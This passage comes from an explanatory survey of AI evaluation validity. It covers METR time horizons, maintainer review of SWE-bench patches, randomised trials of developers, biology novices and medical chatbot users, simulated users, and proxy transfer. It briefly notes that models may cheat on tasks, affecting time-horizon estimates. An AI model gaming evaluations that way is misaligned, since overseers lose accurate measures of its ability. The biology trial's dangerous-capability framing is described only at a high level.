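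Successes also tend to cluster in the same runs. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave agents programming jobs with a median of eight steps, each built on the code the agent had written in earlier steps. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps. If steps succeeded independently at that rate, it would complete about 1% of eight-step jobs, but it completed 18.5% of the jobs. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. That difference could arise because errors carry over into later steps, or because some jobs are easier and some models are better. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the steps starting from correct code, so they can't separate these explanations.

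*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law, which seems right. Evaluators who use the product rule to forecast success on a real job need at least some full runs to find out whether the forecast is too high or too low.

### Task length as a proxy

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, summarises what a model can do by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

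Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and typically pays about four people to attempt each one. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of tasks there were too few usable times, so METR relied on an expert's figure. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for its probability of success p on a task of t minutes:

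ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

A larger α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. Success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 6 and β = 1, it is 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes. With α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is still 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon is only 13 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore the more useful figure for someone who needs reliable work.

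The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a simpler curve, which would follow from applying the product rule to minutes instead of steps. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, a 64-minute horizon would imply 25% success at 128 minutes and 80% at about 21. But human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. The same paper notes that some spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for models, and that models can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long.

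Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve, which allows for the flat stretch, also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curve did.

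Longer tasks differ from short ones in more than length. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), two contractors and a researcher at METR labelled tasks for "messiness", a set of features that they expected to make tasks harder for models. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and models did worst on tasks that were both long and messy. Very few short tasks were messy, so it is hard to tell how much length contributed to the failures. METR warns that its staff chose the features partly because they seemed to trouble current models. This could exaggerate the effect of messiness, and adjustments based on messiness may work less well for much older or newer models.

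METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A model with β = 1 and a horizon of 17 hours would pass about 98% of one-hour tasks, so its estimated horizon would depend mainly on the few longest tasks. A fault in one of those tasks, or a different decision about whether to count cheating as failure, could change the estimate considerably.

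## Comparing test scores with results on the real task

The methods in the last three sections mostly predict one test result from another. Checking whether a score predicts performance on the job requires results from the job itself, or at least from people trying to do it. Some researchers keep a benchmark's tasks and replace one artificial part, such as the grader, with the real thing. Others give AI systems to people with something to accomplish and measure how well the people do.

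### Asking maintainers to judge the patches

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch (a set of changes to the code) as successful if it passes the hidden tests, but in a real project a maintainer must agree to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study that asked maintainers whether they would merge patches five AI models had already written for the benchmark. The tasks, models and patches stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the change of grader.

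Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. This is called *blinding*, and it keeps reviewers from holding AI work to a different standard. The blinding was probably imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise the style of AI-written code.

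Maintainers also reject some good work. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a normalised score of 34 / 68 = 50%.

Dividing by the baseline gives the true share of good patches if the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean only 41% of the patches were good. The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the normalised score between 43% and 63%. METR does not include this uncertainty in its confidence intervals.

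After normalising for the maintainers' inconsistency, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without this adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

These figures assume that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, provide a partial check: the tests had rejected a valid repair for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more faulty tests, but it covered only items that a strong model often failed. The 31 patches weren't a random sample either, so the rate of wrongly rejected repairs is uncertain.

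### Why the maintainers refused patches

Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These last faults matter far more to someone who will maintain the code for years than to someone who just wants the bug fixed.

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests, but most of the difference was patches that the maintainers refused only for their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the patches. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

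These differences can affect how the models rank. METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, the measure of task length from the last section.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon with automated grader | Horizon with maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
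| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second of the five models when the automated grader judges the work, but ties for last when the maintainers do. The rank correlation between the two sets of time horizons is about 0.46, though five models are far too few to estimate it well. The benchmark's tasks are also too similar in length to give stable horizons. METR regards only the overall difference in level between the two sets as well supported.

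The gap between the automated pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate may be growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The difference also did not appear in scikit-learn, one of the three projects.

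The results show that a score of 60% doesn't mean a project could merge 60% of the patches as they stand. METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is also about a year old.

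An earlier study gives a rough idea of how much work a patch can still need after it passes the tests. In August 2025, METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points, but staff who reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, judged that none could be merged as it stood. They estimated that fixing those four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original maintainers typically spent on a whole task.

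This study set a stricter standard than the later one, because a patch also needed adequate tests and documentation. Finding no mergeable patches is also less striking than it sounds. If 40% of the model's test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still include none 13% of the time.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

The 18 tasks came from a larger experiment in which people did the work themselves, sometimes with AI. It was a *randomised controlled trial*, in which chance decided when people could use AI, so that any difference between the results with and without AI would be due only to the AI or luck. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at METR and describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

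Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the time they reported spending on each task, including revisions after review.

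Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

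At the time, according to METR, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Even if such a score is correct, the model may not save developers any time. In an invented example, a developer would need 60 minutes to do a task herself. She spends 20 minutes instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work, and it succeeds half the time. If she spends another 20 minutes tidying up after a success and does the whole task herself after a failure, she spends 20 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes on average. The time saved therefore depends on how long checking and repair take, as well as on the success rate.

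Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its output was unreliable, and the developers accepted less than 44% of it. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code.

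METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The report does not compare these results with any benchmark score.

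METR considers the new data unreliable because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

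AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so the true time saving is likely larger than the estimates. METR thinks AI now speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has a similar gap between written tests and practical work. By 2025, leading language models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, raising concern that they might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

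The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. The five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

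Hong and colleagues chose in advance to use completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Only nine people finished, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the models helped. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably not have found a significant difference.

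Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% *credible interval*, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers planned this analysis only after the main result, so it deserves less weight. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059).

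A trial can fail to find a significant difference even if the models made one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that studies of dangerous abilities choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase in success, and then test whether the data rule it out. Both of the laboratory trial's intervals have an upper limit of 2.62, so a fivefold increase seems unlikely for mid-2025 models and novices like those in the trial, but a doubling remains possible.

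The written benchmarks may still have measured the models' knowledge accurately, but they don't test manual skill or whether a beginner can get useful answers and act on them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, perhaps because it shows how to do manual tasks.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* studied the use of chatbots for medical decisions. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main figures. Doctors wrote 10 scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and 1,298 participants in Britain had to decide what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or a version of Command R), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search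 engine or the National Health Service website.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The news report gives no confidence intervals, but a 60-point drop in identifying conditions is far too large to be chance in a trial of this size.

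Vaccaro and colleagues propose two ratios for interpreting such results. *Uplift* is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. *Synergy* is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. In the Oxford trial, uplift was no more than about 1. Synergy was at most 34.5 / 94.9 = 0.36 for identifying the condition and 44.2 / 56.3 = 0.79 for choosing what to do. The models often gave the right answer on their own, but people using them usually didn't.

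The researchers read about 30 conversations closely and found that participants often left out important symptoms or gave wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small differences in wording could also change the advice a great deal. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, but only the one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital. The other, who wrote "terrible" headache, was told to lie down in a dark room.

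CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* cautions that the trial's participants asked about invented illnesses, and that people may describe their own symptoms differently. Companies have also since replaced the models tested. OpenAI says, citing internal data, that its current models answer health questions much better than the one in the trial. Newer models might also be better at asking for missing information, but a higher score on complete case descriptions would not show that.

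A medical test can also make a model look worse than it is. Another study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when given case descriptions written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial repeat of that study with five leading models and 17 scenarios. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher when the models received messages like those a patient might write than under the original study's restrictions. In susceptible cases, many of the failures occurred because the models had to answer with one of four letters. The paper, which also describes a closer repeat of the original study, concludes that the format affects the result and needs calibration, but not that natural conversation always improves the result.

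### Simulated users as stand-ins for real ones

Recruiting 1,298 people to test every new chatbot would be impractical, so developers often have a language model play the patient or customer. The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that real participants in the Oxford study, unlike simulated patients, often didn't give the chatbots all the relevant information. A test in which the simulated patient recites the full scenario would therefore leave out the main difficulty.

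*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and orders. The agent stayed the same, while either one of 31 language models or one of 451 people played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

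The simulated customers were easier to serve. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time and polite ones 15.3% of the time, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for customers simulated by GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to supply order numbers and other details at once and to complain less when things went wrong. The agent did worse with models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

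Making the simulation more realistic is difficult. The researchers wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. The simulated customer behaved more like a person in some ways, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Using a stronger language model doesn't reliably help either.

The human customers also disagreed with τ-bench's automated grader. They considered 70.6% of the conversations successful when the grader had failed them, and 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful when it had passed them. The grader was often stricter than the customers, whereas SWE-bench Verified's grader was more lenient than the maintainers. Neither the τ-bench grader nor the customers are clearly right, because the grader contains known errors and customers cannot see whether the agent has made the correct entry in the company's database.

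*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the source of the shop-assistant experiment in the first section, compared simulated and real shoppers on 18 τ-bench tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated shopper, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated shoppers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

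Part of the first difference may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated shopper and grouped them by the results. A task with a true success rate of 10% has a 59% chance of showing no successes in five runs, so some tasks in the "never" group probably weren't impossible even with a simulated shopper. This is less likely to explain the second difference, because 60% is not an extreme result.

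The simulation also matched real results more closely for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Testing only with simulated shoppers would have missed the difference between the groups.

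Simulated users can still be useful despite these results. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them to compare many agents cheaply, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Their trial with people showed that simulation can inflate a success rate, but it used only one agent model, so it could not show whether simulation also ranks agents in the wrong order.

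Evaluators also need a way to tell good simulated users from bad ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced 10 faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, ending the conversation too early or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks caught only five or six. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work. The researchers' own checks caught all 10, but the researchers also chose the faults, so a test with faults chosen by somebody else would be more convincing.

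### When a trial and a benchmark disagree

A trial can give a disappointing result even if the benchmark is accurate. The benchmark usually measures what an AI system can do alone, while the trial compares what a person achieves with and without it. An experienced developer may gain little from a system that solves half of her tasks, because she could have solved nearly all of them herself.

The test score and the real-task result may also come from different AI systems. The Oxford trial appeared in February 2026 but tested GPT-4o, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Neither trial contradicts a high benchmark score for a newer model, but both give a reason to ask for evidence that the newer model overcomes the same obstacles.

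The trials also leave a wide range of effects possible. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a modest disadvantage and an effect large enough to worry about. It doesn't rule out a 1.5-fold improvement, which someone might have expected from benchmark scores.

A single trial can't establish or refute criterion validity, because that depends on how results vary from one system to another. If people using any chatbot always identified the condition half as often as the chatbot did alone, the chatbot's own score would greatly overstate how useful it was, but half that score would perfectly predict how often its users identified the condition. To find out whether something like this is true, researchers would have to repeat the Oxford trial, which included three chatbots, with many more.

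### What each kind of comparison can establish

Replacing only the grader, as in the review of SWE-bench Verified patches, takes fairly little effort and can show how much of a score depends on faults the grader doesn't detect. It doesn't show whether the tasks resemble the job or whether using the AI would save anyone time. Replacing only the simulated users with real people can likewise isolate faults in the simulation.

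Randomising tasks, as in the developer trials, lets researchers compare each person's work with and without AI. Differences in skill between people then matter less, so 16 developers can be enough to detect a moderate effect. But participants have to be willing to do half their work without AI. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. This would make developers less likely to hold back tasks, but it would probably discourage more of them from taking part and make the effect harder to detect.

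Randomly assigning people to work either with or without AI is useful when they learn from doing the task. Someone who has grown cells with a chatbot's help will remember what they learned when they try again without it. But people vary widely, so this kind of trial needs many more participants than one in which each person works both ways, especially when few succeed.

Researchers also need results for the AI alone to see where a benefit is lost. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The Oxford trial tested all three, so researchers could trace the loss to the conversation. The developer trial compared only people with and without AI, although the August 2025 study later ran an AI alone on 18 of the trial's tasks. In the laboratory trial, a language model alone could not have done the physical work.

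Such trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. The laboratory trial called for nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time (153 people for 39 sessions of four hours), and the first developer trial took about 500 hours of work at $150 an hour. Planning, running and analysing a large trial can take months, by which time newer models are available. Researchers also can't ethically ask participants to carry out a harmful task, so they use a safe task that resembles it. The safe task is itself a proxy, and somebody has to check that performance on it predicts performance on the harmful one.

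Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a safe task as a proxy if it explains more than about 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks that researchers did not use to fit the prediction. This is a low threshold. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and the typical prediction error would still be 87% as large as the error from guessing the average.

They also propose using a regression on a new model's benchmark scores to forecast its uplift, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This would make each trial more useful, but the regression needs several trials of the same task with different models. A regression with two benchmark scores and a constant needs at least three such trials to fit and more to test. The developer, laboratory and medical trials can't be pooled to fit it, because each measured a different outcome.

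## Why a proxy can fail on a new kind of system

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, like any proxy formula, works for a new system only if the proxy and target are related in the same way as they were for the models used to calibrate it.

This requirement has an exact form. Once we know a system's proxy score, its design must tell us nothing more about its target score:

P(target score | proxy score, design) = P(target score | proxy score).

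This is the *transfer condition*. The vertical bar means "given", and "design" means any way the new system might differ from the calibration models, including in its architecture, training and harness.

A proxy can meet the condition without being accurate. If a test's forecasts are typically 15 points off for both old and new designs, and no more likely to be too high for one than for the other, the test transfers. However, a test that correlates 0.99 with the target among old designs can still fail on a new one. A new design can also have a large effect on scores and still meet the condition. It might raise the proxy score by 20 points, as long as the target score rises by the amount the formula predicts.

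### A surrogate that improved while deaths rose

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so drug trials often measure a *surrogate outcome* instead, such as blood pressure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice described when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria. The treatment must affect the surrogate, it must affect the true outcome, and the true outcome must depend on the surrogate. The fourth criterion is that once the surrogate is known, the true outcome must not depend on the treatment.

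The last criterion is the same as the transfer condition, with "treatment" in place of "design". Prentice wrote it in terms of the rate λ at which patients reach the true outcome, such as death. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the rate given the surrogate S and the treatment Z must equal the rate given S alone at every time t: λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S). A surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment may fail them for another.

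The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example of a proxy failing. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reports that the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

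The drugs did suppress the extra beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that heart rhythm disturbances were about as common in patients taking the drugs as in those who weren't, but were more often fatal in those taking them. Among untreated patients, those with few extra beats tended to be at lower risk. Patients taking the drugs also had few extra beats, but for a different reason, and the drugs added a danger of their own. Two patients with equally few extra beats could therefore have very different risks if only one took a drug.

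People can also read too much into a proxy's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors were wrong to apply the CAST result, which came from heart attack patients, to people with other heart conditions without direct evidence. Similarly, a proxy test that fails on one new AI design may still work on another.

Few surrogates are likely to meet Prentice's last criterion exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Few proxy tests for AI are likely to meet it either, because a comparison of enough systems would nearly always find some small effect of design. An evaluator can instead ask whether the effect is large enough to change a decision.

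In a randomized drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, but nobody assigns designs to AI systems at random. A new architecture often comes with newer training data and more computing power. If the relation between proxy and target changes, the evaluator knows that the old formula no longer works but not which difference is responsible.

### Why measurement invariance is not enough

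Measurement invariance is a related idea from psychology. Formally, it requires people or systems with the same underlying ability to have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to:

P(test score | ability, group) = P(test score | ability).

The bar exam probably violates this for a language model that has memorised sample questions.

Measurement invariance starts from the ability, which nobody can observe, while the transfer condition starts from the observed score. A test can therefore have the first property and still fail the second. Suppose old designs have an average ability of 50 and new designs an average of 70, with the same spread in each group, and that a test measures both equally well with a reliability of 0.80. The best estimate of a system's ability is then

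0.80 × score + 0.20 × group average.

For a score of 70, this gives an estimated ability of 66 for an old design and 70 for a new one, because a high score from a generally weaker group is more likely to be partly luck. If performance on the target depends only on ability, a formula fitted to old designs will underestimate the performance of new ones by the equivalent of 4 points of ability, even though the test is fair to both. With a reliability of 0.95, the gap would be only 1 point, so a more precise proxy reduces this problem.

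A proxy test can measure reasoning equally well in two kinds of AI system, a property called measurement invariance, even if the systems use different abilities on the target task. Evidence of measurement invariance is therefore useful, but it can't replace results on the target task.

### Detecting a changed relation

Suppose the calibration models give the formula

target = 0.9 × proxy − 20,

with errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. A proxy score of 70 predicts a target score of 43. The table shows three ways in which a new design could depart from this formula. All the figures are hypothetical, and the ranges should contain about 95% of systems.

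| Systems | Relation | Target at proxy 50 | Target at proxy 70 | Target at proxy 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration models | 0.9 × proxy − 20 | 25 ± 6 | 43 ± 6 | 61 ± 6 |
| New design, shifted line | 0.9 × proxy − 35 | 10 ± 6 | 28 ± 6 | 46 ± 6 |
| New design, changed slope | 0.5 × proxy + 8 | 33 ± 6 | 43 ± 6 | 53 ± 6 |
| New design, wider scatter | 0.9 × proxy − 20 | 25 ± 24 | 43 ± 24 | 61 ± 24 |

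If the line shifts, every forecast is 15 points too high. If the slope changes, the forecast is right for systems that score 70 but too low for weaker systems and too high for stronger ones, so an evaluator who checked only systems that scored about 70 would miss the problem. If the scatter widens, the formula is still right on average but much less accurate for individual systems.

To look for these changes, the evaluator adds a variable called "new" to the regression. It is 1 for systems of the new design and 0 for the others:

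target = a + b × proxy + c × new + d × new × proxy.

A shifted line gives c = −15 and d = 0. The changed slope gives c = 28 and d = −0.4, whose effects cancel out at a proxy score of 70. Wider scatter leaves c and d at about zero, so the evaluator also has to compare the size of the errors in the two groups. In this example, the standard deviation of the errors would be 12 points instead of 3.

If one system of the new design scores 70 on the proxy and 28 on the target, its target score is five standard deviations below the forecast, so the old formula has almost certainly failed for that system. But it takes several systems of the new design to tell whether the line relating proxy scores to target scores has shifted, changed slope or become less reliable.

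Even four systems may be too few to detect a change in slope. If the standard deviation is 5 points for their proxy scores and 3 points for their errors, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a shift in the line and 0.3 for a change in its slope. The 15-point shift would be obvious, but the slope change of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that the proxy transfers.

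New designs also tend to be more capable than old ones, so when a proxy fails on a new design, it is hard to tell whether the design or the higher capability is responsible. The relation between proxy scores and real-task performance might curve at high scores for every design, in which case a straight line fitted to weaker systems would fail even without a change in design. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs old and new systems with similar proxy scores. A small or partly trained version of the new design may score low enough to be compared with older systems.

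### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

A proxy's estimates can be far off simply because the new models are stronger. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 of the benchmark's items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models.

The researchers ran two tests, 100 times each. In one, they calibrated on a random 75% of the models and predicted the performance of the rest. In the other, they calibrated on the weakest 50% and predicted the strongest 30%, so every model they predicted was better than every model they calibrated on. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

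| Method | Randomly chosen models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Item response theory combined with grouped items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The most accurate method for randomly chosen models was among the least accurate for stronger ones. The plain pass rate did about equally well in both tests because it doesn't use other models' results.

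Adding items barely helps if the formula is fitted to the wrong relation. With 200 randomly sampled items instead of 50, the regression's predictions for the stronger models were still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain pass rate. Part of the reason may be that the regression penalises large weights, which tends to pull its predictions towards the calibration models' average.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting was the only method that still beat the plain pass rate on average, doing so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the new model's own pass rate and corrects it if the sampled items were unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. A regression based on other models' results predicts 60% for those 50 items and 56% for the other 950, which suggests the sample was slightly easy. The method subtracts 950/1,000 of that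 4-point difference from the pass rate, giving an estimate of 56.2%. If the regression is poor, the correction is mostly noise around zero, so the estimate stays close to the plain pass rate.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the calibration models, item by item. Two models that each pass 80% of items would agree on 68% of them by chance (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For nearly all the methods except the plain pass rate, errors tended to be larger for less similar models. The correlations were often modest, but they suggest that the size of the errors depends on which items a model passes as well as how many.

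This shows that extrapolating to stronger models can fail. It doesn't isolate the effect of a design change, because the researchers sorted the models by accuracy. The second test is also harder than predicting the next release usually is, because it skips the models between the weakest half and the strongest 30%.

### Forecasting later models from earlier ones

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a more recent study, seems much more encouraging. It collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. Its method, BenchPress, estimates each missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and two patterns in how models' strengths differ.

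A test on later models covered 27 released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. Each model's benchmark scores were predicted using only models released before it, plus 1, 5 or 10 of its own scores. The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The last figure understates the prediction error, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores and a median error of only 0.5 points when ten of them were known. Those ten count as zeros, so if BenchPress predicted all the other 11, the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. Models with many scores are less affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores, and its error with ten known was 5.7 points. The figure for one known score, 9.20, is also barely affected, so it is a fairer guide to how well BenchPress does with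 little information.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they predict different models. BenchPress had to predict later models, but not necessarily stronger ones. The 27 include small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, and the earlier releases probably included models at least as strong as many of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress does not address the problem of predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

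BenchPress also uses more information about the new model. Its five known scores come from five whole benchmarks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' methods use 50 items from one. The two papers also summarise errors differently. One reports a median, which ignores how bad the worst predictions are, and the other an average, which includes them, so the errors of 4.83 and 12.8 points aren't directly comparable.

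In these studies, forecasts are more accurate for a new model that resembles the calibration models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed calibration models whose scores closely tracked those of the model being predicted, the errors grew. BenchPress also predicted the newest third of models less accurately when it learned from the oldest third than from the middle third. Removing other models by the same developer made no statistically significant difference, so having similar scores seems to matter more than having the same developer.

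### How image models left the line

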